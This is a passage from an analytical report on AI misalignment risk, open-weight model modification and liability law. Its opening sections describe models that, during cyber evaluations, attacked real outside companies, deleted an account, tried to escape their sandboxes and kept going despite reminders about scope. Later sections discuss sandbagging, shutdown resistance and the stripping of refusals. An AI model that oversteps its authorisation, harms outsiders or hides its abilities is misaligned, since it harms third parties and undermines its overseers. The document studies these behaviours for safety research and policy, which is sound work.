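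| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked the company with the similar name; in the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, failed to abort the task and took over an outsider's machine | The model used up its allowance of tokens |

The damage could have been worse. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them, and the repository removed the package within an hour. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but another configuration error stopped the command to do so from working.

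Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Those incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. It later found the fourth, from January 2026, among transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The rate in the British tests was about one in five. In both cases someone had told the model to carry out a cyberattack, so neither rate estimates c, the chance that an ordinary deployment does something harmful. The gap between the rates suggests that c depends heavily on the task and the surroundings.

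### Misreading or recklessness

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had generally written that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from a model's stated beliefs. Better skill might solve the problem if a model attacks a real company only because it has misread its surroundings, but if it would have attacked anyway, the problem is its disposition. Anthropic's researchers tried to distinguish between these explanations by replaying the transcripts with changes.

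Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were first shown, one at a time, the outputs the model had received during the incident. The copies judged 79 percent of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly described only about 1 percent of them that way. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without the added evidence. A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload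 it instead.

Reminders about the permitted scope quickly lost much of their effect. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it was already doing so, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

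Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but usually said that it had permission. It accessed or attacked the company's system in about 69 percent of unmodified replays. A notice on that system forbidding access reduced this to about 23 percent, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Its failure looks more like a mistake about authorisation, but a careless one, since it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5 percent of replays.

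The internal research model stopped on its own, but in replays from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would take about 130 actions for the model to be more likely than not to have stopped (1 − 0.945¹³ ≈ 52 percent). If the decisions are correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth. When the researchers offered the model a way to end the task without penalty just after it had lost its target, it accepted within four turns every time.

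These experiments support Anthropic's diagnosis that the models tend to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue and to proceed despite possible harm. They don't establish what, if anything, a model believes. The replays also start partway through a run, after the model has begun to misbehave, and the researchers relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. Anthropic was assessing its own products, though it published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

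Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with one another or hid their actions. The models caused harm by their own conduct, but the incidents were far from a loss of control. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when no one has asked the model for a cyberattack.

### Whether capability explains the differences between models

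To compare models, Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation. In one, the model could get the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious file or breaking into an outsider's system. Another set of tests gave models software jobs unrelated to cybersecurity that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they were working in.

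| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the first test. Anthropic also describes it as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but its figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

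Mythos 5 may have done more harm than some older models partly because it was more capable, since those models may have failed before they could do anything severe. But greater capability can't easily explain why the rate fell to 33 percent in Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable of the models it compared.

A more direct test compares versions of the same model that were trained differently. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent under testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it would slow its model development while overhauling its research and training systems. Anthropic built a simplified simulation inspired by the hack and kept the technical steps easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 deliberately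 trained to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored) attacked in 38 percent of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. A difference in capability probably doesn't explain this result, since both versions came from the same model and the steps were simple.

Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 supports the same conclusion. The company trained one version with exercises in which the right response to a legitimate obstacle was to accept failure, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's conduct.

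In a later experiment, researchers continued training a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training, using a wider set of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both models started from the same weights, so this is fairly good evidence that a developer's choices about dispositions affect how every unaltered copy behaves.

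Capability could still matter less directly. The newer models less often concluded that the environment was fake, which may reflect better judgment as well as better intentions. But even when they did conclude this, they took severe actions less often than Mythos 5 did, which is harder to attribute to judgment. Huang and colleagues found that capability and disposition can also change together. In several of Alibaba's Qwen models, turning on extended reasoning improved performance and also made the models more inclined to pursue aims their users didn't intend.

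The percentages deserve less confidence than the comparison, because an automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly written that the environment was fake in some way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries more generally that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model or only taught it to do well on alignment tests. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it probably didn't train the newer models to pass that measure. But the models might still have become better at noticing tests and behaving well in them.

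### Concealed underperformance

METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) charts incidents by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and by deceptiveness. Anthropic's incidents involved a lot of overreach and no attempt at concealment. A model can also do harm without breaking into anything, by quietly working below its ability. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which models hid their abilities by underperforming on tests.

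If copies of a model shared this tendency in their ordinary work, they could slow or distort a whole field of research without causing any single event that someone would report as an incident. The tendency is also a problem for the capability-ceiling view, because assessors find a model's ceiling by getting it to do its best, and a model that quietly does less will make the ceiling look lower than it is.

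### The dispute over propensity research

Critics have argued that experiments on models' tendencies prove less than they seem to. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticised such work as anecdotal and lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. For instance, a researcher can adjust a scenario until a model resists being shut down and then report that the model resists shutdown, even though a sufficiently contrived scenario might have produced almost any behaviour.

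In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) set out to answer this criticism. They registered their plan in advance and tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings, such as filtering email or reviewing security alerts. Each setting gave the model a chance to act without authorization, for example by suppressing a message that advised its employer to stop using it. The researchers varied 12 features of the settings independently and at random, and collected more than 600,000 samples.

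Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system that is calculating how to achieve its goals. One was whether humans would review its actions. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, gave it no such reason to misbehave. The researchers then estimated each feature's effect with a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

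Here b is the baseline for a particular model and setting, F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, and each function c gives how much a feature raises or lowers the log-odds. A feature's effect is thus the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, and a rate of 33 percent to 50 percent.

The design helps to distinguish between rival explanations for why a model interferes with its shutdown. If the model has a general tendency towards self-preservation, removing the threat should reduce its interference in other situations too. If the scenario merely tricked the model, the threat may make no particular difference. When researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, some of the drop in misbehaviour would happen anyway because they selected an unusually bad starting point. To reduce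 this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features and models.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained behaviour about equally well. More capable models didn't respond more to strategic features overall, although there was some evidence that they were more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's. Instructions had large effects, including those that gave the model a goal or told it not to act in ways people would disapprove of. These results give only limited support to the fear that models misbehave as part of a calculated plan. But if an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer loses them whether the agent acted from calculation or confusion.

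The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first versions of the tests, and had to change the settings to produce enough of it to study. Much of what they did see was fairly benign. Azarm and colleagues, whose low estimates of power-seeking are described in the first section, found that other problems were more pronounced. These included models resisting changes to their goals and specification gaming, where a model satisfies the wording of a task but defeats its purpose. That fits Anthropic's incidents, in which the models were too persistent in trying to finish an exercise and showed no wider goals.

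### How strong the evidence for loss of control is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including self-preservation, reward hacking and strategic deception. Three reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

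The reviewers concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a description of the evidence's quality and direction rather than an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but the reviewers weren't sure whether models were deceiving people in pursuit of a goal or reproducing familiar patterns in response to artificial prompts. The two studies of whether a model could copy itself and keep running without help reached opposite conclusions. No study scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to the real world.

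This is a reasonable warning against treating a striking demonstration as proof. The reviewers had chosen studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured alarming results, and the verdict was still only weakly positive. But the review covers only models available up to mid-2025 and systems that seek power without anyone intending it, leaving out cases where people gradually hand over too many decisions. The incidents of 2026 involve later models that showed little sign of seeking power, so they neither confirm nor refute the review's verdict. They do show that unaltered models can harm outsiders, a weaker claim than that people could lose control of them.

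Better evidence about the gravest dangers may be hard to get. Uuk and colleagues point out that testing some properties realistically might be irresponsible, since nobody should let a model try to spread across the open internet to see whether it can.

### METR's view that limited capability keeps the risk low

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave several reasons to think misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It argued, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

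METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

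Defenders of the capability-ceiling view can fairly cite this judgment, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its dispositions. But METR was judging catastrophic risk, and the same limits on capability didn't prevent Mythos 5 from getting into a security company's database. Those limits also protect people only until models become more capable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe by its own conduct, and a 10 percent chance that it would do so if it were capable. The overall risk is 0.1 percent, and better dispositions that cut the 10 percent to 1 percent would lower it by 0.09 percentage points. If the chance that the model is capable rises to 50 percent, the overall risk becomes 5 percent, and the same improvement lowers it by 4.5 points. In any calculation of this form, good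 dispositions become more valuable as capability grows.

That growth may already be under way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considered the danger that AI could greatly accelerate AI research. With much more access to private data this time, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

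### Whether open release makes it worse

Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.AI, hold that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely, and there is a good argument for their position. An unaltered open-weight copy has the same tendencies as a hosted copy, and its users have the same interest in keeping it under control. If limited capability is the main protection against this risk, the most worrying models are the strongest ones, which are mostly closed.

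However, Tse and colleagues' own framework gives reasons to expect a difference. The accident risks it lists include flaws that spread from shared open models, such as an ability to game monitoring after release. The developer of an open-weight model can't correct or recall every copy with such a flaw. Tse and colleagues say they will add loss of control to the framework if evidence emerges that open release increases it.

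Such evidence would be hard to collect. Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident, which the company noticed only while assembling stored transcripts to share with METR. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open-weight models can't observe how people use them after release, and many people who run those models may never examine their own records. A shortage of reported incidents with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that the models behave well.

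## Who is responsible for a modified model

According to the third reply, anyone who alters a model takes on responsibility for what it does afterwards. This seems fair when someone removes a model's refusals on purpose and uses the copy to write malware. But the reply runs together three claims:

- The modifier is morally to blame for the harm.
- The modifier is legally liable, so a court or regulator can demand payment or compliance.
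- The original developer no longer bears any responsibility.

The first claim is usually true of people who strip a model to do harm. The second depends on the law and on finding the modifier. The third doesn't follow from the other two, because one person's responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce another's. A speeding driver and a mechanic who botched the brakes can both be to blame for the same crash. Tse and colleagues write that it is "not yet settled" who bears responsibility when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

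### A later free choice

The moral argument that the developer isn't responsible rests on the modifier's free choice. The developer trained the model to refuse and neither intended nor controlled what happened next. The modifier knew what the refusals were for and removed them anyway. When an adult knowingly chooses to do harm, we usually blame that person and not whoever supplied the means. A shop that sells a kitchen knife isn't to blame for a stabbing. Without some such principle, people would be responsible for almost anything others did with their work.

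The usual argument for holding developers responsible is that some of other people's free choices are easy to foresee. A decorator who leaves a client's front door unlocked should expect that someone might steal the jewellery, even though the decorator isn't the thief. Developers of open-weight models are in a similar position, since by early 2026 people were publishing hundreds of new models a month with the safeguards stripped out. Courts already reason this way about other products. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite a 1995 Ohio ruling that a manufacturer isn't responsible for every misuse, but that failing to design against a foreseeable one can make the design defective, as well as German rulings on the duty to warn about foreseeable misuse.

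Foreseeing misuse isn't enough to make a developer responsible for it, because knife makers can foresee stabbings. Responsibility also depends on how bad the harm could be, what precautions were available and what benefits those precautions would have prevented. A developer whose model could help with a biological weapon once fine-tuning removes its safeguards bears more responsibility than one whose model writes advertisements, even if both can be equally sure that someone will remove them. A model's maximum capability therefore affects the developer's blame as well as the risk.

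The free-choice argument would also clear people its supporters want to blame. The person who strips a model of its dispositions is often not the one who does the harm, since a single account can publish a copy that thousands of people download. If a later free choice cleared everyone who acted earlier, the publisher would not be to blame when a downloader chose to use the copy for fraud. Anyone who thinks the publisher shares the blame has to argue that the fraud was foreseeable, and that reasoning applies to the developer as well. The developer's responsibility differs from the publisher's only in degree, though it may deserve much less blame because it tried to prevent what the publisher made easy.

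The argument also doesn't apply to a company that weakens a model's refusals by accident, because the company didn't knowingly choose to remove them. If the company is to blame, it is for failing to check, and a developer who knew of the danger and didn't warn the company may share the blame.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly the person or company that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

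The EU AI Act doesn't state who must comply when someone else modifies a general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Its article on modifiers covers only high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, adds that after fine-tuning, a provider's duties should be limited to the modification. Hacker and Holweg argue that "provider" here must include modifiers, because otherwise someone could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have a duty to test the result.

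The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret "provider" to include anyone whose modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

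The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more categorical, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and giving the one-third test as the condition. But it also says the guidelines are non-binding, calls for case-by-case assessment and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

### The one-third test in numbers

A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at about six operations per weight for each token, two to produce the output and four to work out the adjustments:

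operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7, or 4.2 × 10^18 operations. A third of 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24, so this fine-tuning uses roughly a millionth of the computing in the test. The last column of the table shows how long each amount would take on a single AI chip, assuming the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

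| Amount of training | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 3 hours |
| A third of 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| A third of 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 260 years |

To reach the highest figure, the modifier would have to train the same model on about 8 trillion tokens. Ten million is a high estimate for removing refusals. In some experiments, a hundred examples were enough to weaken a model's safety badly, which at 500 tokens each is only 50,000 tokens. Some methods edit the weights directly and need hardly any training.

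The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most people who adapt a model face no extra regulation. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, the Commission expected few current modifications to meet it. A high threshold makes sense for a company that adapts a model to sort invoices. But the test measures how much someone trained the model, and stripping out a model's dispositions takes very little training relative to how much it changes the model's behavior.

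### When the test misses cheap stripping

The European Commission could still treat someone who removes a model's safeguards as a provider under the guidelines' underlying rule, because a powerful model that now answers requests about biological weapons plausibly carries a different systemic risk. But the modifier could point to the FAQ, and the Commission has promised to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

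Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third test and add "consequence scanning", a structured check for new or greater risks. Failing either test would normally make the modifier a provider. They conclude that disabling refusals by changing the weights is typically a substantial modification, however little computing it takes. They were responding to an early draft of the guidelines, but the final version kept the one-third figure, so their criticism still applies.

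Their test suits stripping better because it is based on the effect of a change, but it is harder to apply. They accept that even minimal fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, so a quick check might miss something important, while a thorough one would burden thousands of companies whose projects are harmless. They propose simpler compliance for small firms, which would ease the burden but wouldn't make the check more reliable.

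A modifier who becomes a provider might take on few new duties. The Commission limits a modifier's documentation duties to the changes and the new training data. Providers who release a model without systemic risk under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most documentation duties, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Someone who publishes a small model with its refusals removed might therefore satisfy the Act by adopting a copyright policy and summarising the harmful examples used to remove them. Someone who removes a model's refusals for private use puts nothing on the market, so they probably aren't a provider. The safety duties would apply only to modified models with systemic risk.

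The original developer usually keeps its own duties when someone else modifies its model. Slaughter and May note that both the modifier and the original provider may have to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. High-risk systems are an exception. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, the first provider of a system stops being its provider when someone else takes over that role, for example by turning the system into a high-risk one. The first provider must still tell the new one about known limitations and failures, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The developer is released from only one set of duties for one system, which is much less than the third claim requires.

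### Easy misuse and "significant technical modification"

The same regulation bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban unintentionally if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation mentions refusal training as one such safeguard. Providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

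While legislators were negotiating the text, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers who took appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems or get around the safeguards. The legislators accepted only part of this. A provider's safeguards must account for foreseeable ways of getting around them, except those that need significant technical modification.

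Neither the ban nor its explanatory recital defines that phrase. If "significant" refers to effort, removing a small model's refusals with a single command hardly qualifies, and the developer might be responsible for what the modified copy produces. If it refers to the change in behaviour, removing the refusals is about as significant as a modification can be. Under the recital, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the system, including whether it was open source. That would probably protect a developer who can't reach the copies, at least from a duty to correct them.

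### Product liability from December 2026

The AI Act sets rules for providers but doesn't establish who must compensate victims. The main new EU law on compensation is the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Union, 2024). It makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products without the victim having to prove fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date. Some countries are late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

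Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial" should mean the same as in the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. This would make the two laws consistent, but if courts also adopted the Commission's one-third test, removing a model's dispositions with little compute would fall outside both. Courts don't have to adopt the test, because the Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act.

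Courts might instead look to the EU's general rules on product safety. Under those rules, a change by someone other than the end user is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the original risk assessment and it either alters the hazard or raises the risk. Stripping a model of its safeguards clearly raises the risk. But a developer who has followed the capability-ceiling view will have foreseen this change, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. On a literal reading of the test, the modifier could then argue that the change wasn't substantial. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because accepting it would reward the modifier for the developer's diligence.

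The directive also excuses a new manufacturer from defects in parts that the modification didn't affect. This exemption works for a car with replacement brakes, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network, where the same weights hold both the model's knowledge and its refusals.

Hacker and Holweg suggest comparing how the original and modified models behave. If the original doesn't produce the harmful output to a statistically significant extent, only the modifier is liable. If it does, the original provider is liable, and where both contributed, a victim may be able to claim the full amount from either. When someone has removed a model's refusals, the comparison points to the modifier, because the original refused and the copy complied. The developer then gets full credit for a disposition that anyone could remove. But Hacker and Holweg also write that developers can be liable for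 failing to guard against foreseeable alteration, so the comparison can't settle every case.

Responsibility is harder to assign when fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards by accident. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, maths training raised the larger Llama model's rate of harmful responses from 5.1 to 6.9 percent. If the altered model still gave every harmful response the original would have given, those responses made up about three quarters of its total (5.1 ÷ 6.9). A victim would struggle to show whether a particular response came from the original training or the later change.

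Many victims will fall outside the directive anyway. It covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover lost money, so someone who loses their savings to a phishing email would need another legal basis for a claim. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect many hobbyists who publish stripped models.

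Other claims depend on each country's law, and liability usually turns on whether someone took reasonable care. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to require whatever precautions are reasonable given each party's control over the model. They cite a 2013 German ruling that Google had to act on defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. Google could correct its own service, but the developer of an open-weight model can't correct copies that other people hold. Januschewsky describes a similar limit in the new directive, under which a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply security updates only while it still controls the software. If duties depend on control, a developer who publishes the weights will have fewer duties afterwards than one who keeps them private. The sensible remedy is to judge the decision to publish, since the developer had complete control over it.

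The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it, leaving what Hacker and Holweg call a significant gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the case for trying again and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

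### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting its training into stages. But the law's duties apply to developers who have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves, and not to someone who downloads the weights and uses 4.2 × 10^18 operations to remove the refusals. Covered developers must publish a transparency report for each new model and for each substantially modified version of an existing one.

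New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes almost everyone who strips safeguards from models as a hobby or for a small criminal business. Both laws are aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models, and neither was designed to hold people who modify models responsible for what they do.

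### What liability can't reach

A victim can't sue the person who modified a model if nobody can identify that person. Tse and colleagues note that developers can't trace misuse of an open-weight model back to its source. Researchers can sometimes infer which original a modified model came from, or embed a hidden mark in the weights that survives some changes. Both methods can fail against a determined modifier, and even when they work, they identify the original model but not the person who altered it.

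Licences that forbid harmful uses have the same weakness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence prohibited it. European enforcement also assumes a company that will respond to regulators. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. Someone who releases a modified model from an anonymous account has no reason to join such discussions.

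Money sets another limit. If q is the chance that a victim identifies the modifier and wins, D the damage and A what the modifier owns, then

expected payment = q × min(D, A).

In an invented case, the probability q that the modifier has to pay is 5 percent, the damage is $5 million and the modifier owns $50,000. The expected payment is $2,500, or 0.05 percent of the damage, which would hardly deter a modifier who cared only about money. A large developer is easy to find and can pay $5 million, so the threat of a lawsuit has far more effect on its decisions. But no payment can reverse deaths, and if a disaster cost $1 trillion, a developer worth $100 billion could pay at most a tenth of it.

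Liability can therefore give a business that customises models a reason to test them. But it is least effective against people who anonymously strip models of their dispositions, and the third reply depends most on deterring those people.

Blame is also a poor guide to who can prevent the harm. Hacker and Holweg argue for regulating the developers of coding models on a principle from the economics of law, that duties should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. One developer can act at the source, while a thousand companies would otherwise have to act downstream. The same reasoning applies to stripping. The developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, release the model in stages or keep the weights private, and each of these works even if no one finds the modifier. A developer deciding whether to publish has to count all the expected harm, including harm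 for which someone else would be to blame.

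## What a removable safeguard adds to the others

A developer may still have good reason to include a safeguard that people can remove. The fourth reply is that a safeguard doesn't have to be sufficient by itself, because others catch some of what it misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes versions of it in nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants, where a single failure can kill people. The layers are meant to be independent, so that nobody has to rely on any one of them. How much a model's refusals add therefore depends on which other layers are in place and whether the same attack defeats them all.

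### Which layers survive release

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and society's ability to resist and recover from harm. The table below splits training in two because withholding dangerous knowledge from a model works differently from teaching it to refuse. It combines deployment and monitoring because both depend on somebody controlling access to the model.

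| Layer | Example | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out hazardous biology | Remains | Remains until someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Trained dispositions | Refusals | Remain, though some prompts get around them | Remain until someone removes them |
| Outer filters and monitoring | Blocking harmful answers, banning accounts | Remain under the provider's control | Optional for the user |
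| Society's defences | Checks on orders for DNA, fraud detection | Remain | Remain |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recommends releasing filters alongside open-weight models but describes them as trivial to disable. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can still filter their requests, so this safeguard is missing only for people who run the model themselves or use a host that doesn't filter.

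Society's defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights can strengthen these defences, because defenders can adapt a model on their own computers and respond faster. This lowers the overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain new capabilities.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a hosted model's refusals let through 10 percent of harmful attempts, the provider's filters let through 20 percent and society's defences let through 30 percent. These figures are invented. If the layers fail independently, the share of attempts that get past all three is

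0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

Without the refusals, the chance of an attempt succeeding would be 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percent. Refusals that fail one time in ten still cut that chance tenfold.

Real layers are unlikely to be fully independent. An attacker who can get around refusals is probably good at getting around filters too, and the same trick may work on both. Suppose 5 percent of attackers can defeat all three layers, and the layers work as before against everyone else. The share of attackers who succeed is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006, or 5.57 percent.

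| | With refusals | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 0.6% | 6% |
| 5% of attackers defeat every layer | 5.57% | 10.7% |

The refusals stop about five of every 100 attempts in both cases, but in the second case they cut successful attempts by only about half. The success rate in that case also can't fall below 5 percent, however much the developer improves the layers against ordinary attackers. Perfect refusals for the other 95 percent would lower it only from 5.57 to 5 percent. A mediocre fourth layer that stopped half of all attempts, including those by the most skilled attackers, would lower it to about 2.8 percent.

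Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail independently 10 percent of the time, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion. If they always fail together, the other nine add nothing to the first, and the risk stays at 10 percent.

Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven alignment techniques. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI model's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The same six conditions threaten the last two, and five of those six also threaten learning from human ratings. One of the shared conditions is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.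 If one round of fine-tuning can undo several trained dispositions, a developer who counts each as a separate layer of protection will overestimate how well they protect together. Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which are more likely to fail for different reasons.

Users who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out the filters. With the same invented figures, an attempt succeeds 3 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.30) with an unaltered copy and 30 percent of the time with a stripped one. If 20 percent of the people who intend harm have a stripped copy, as in the earlier worked example, the average success rate is 8.4 percent. It would be 30 percent if the developer had never trained the model to refuse. The refusals therefore stop about 22 of every 100 attempts, compared with about five for the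 hosted model, because there is no filter to catch the same attempts. This benefit shrinks as stripped copies spread. If 90 percent of these people have one, refusals stop fewer than three attempts in 100.

A model's good conduct is a more dependable safeguard when the danger comes from the model's own actions, because users don't want to remove it. It matters most when another safeguard fails by accident. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, so outsiders' safety depended largely on the models' restraint.

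### How a safety case uses delay

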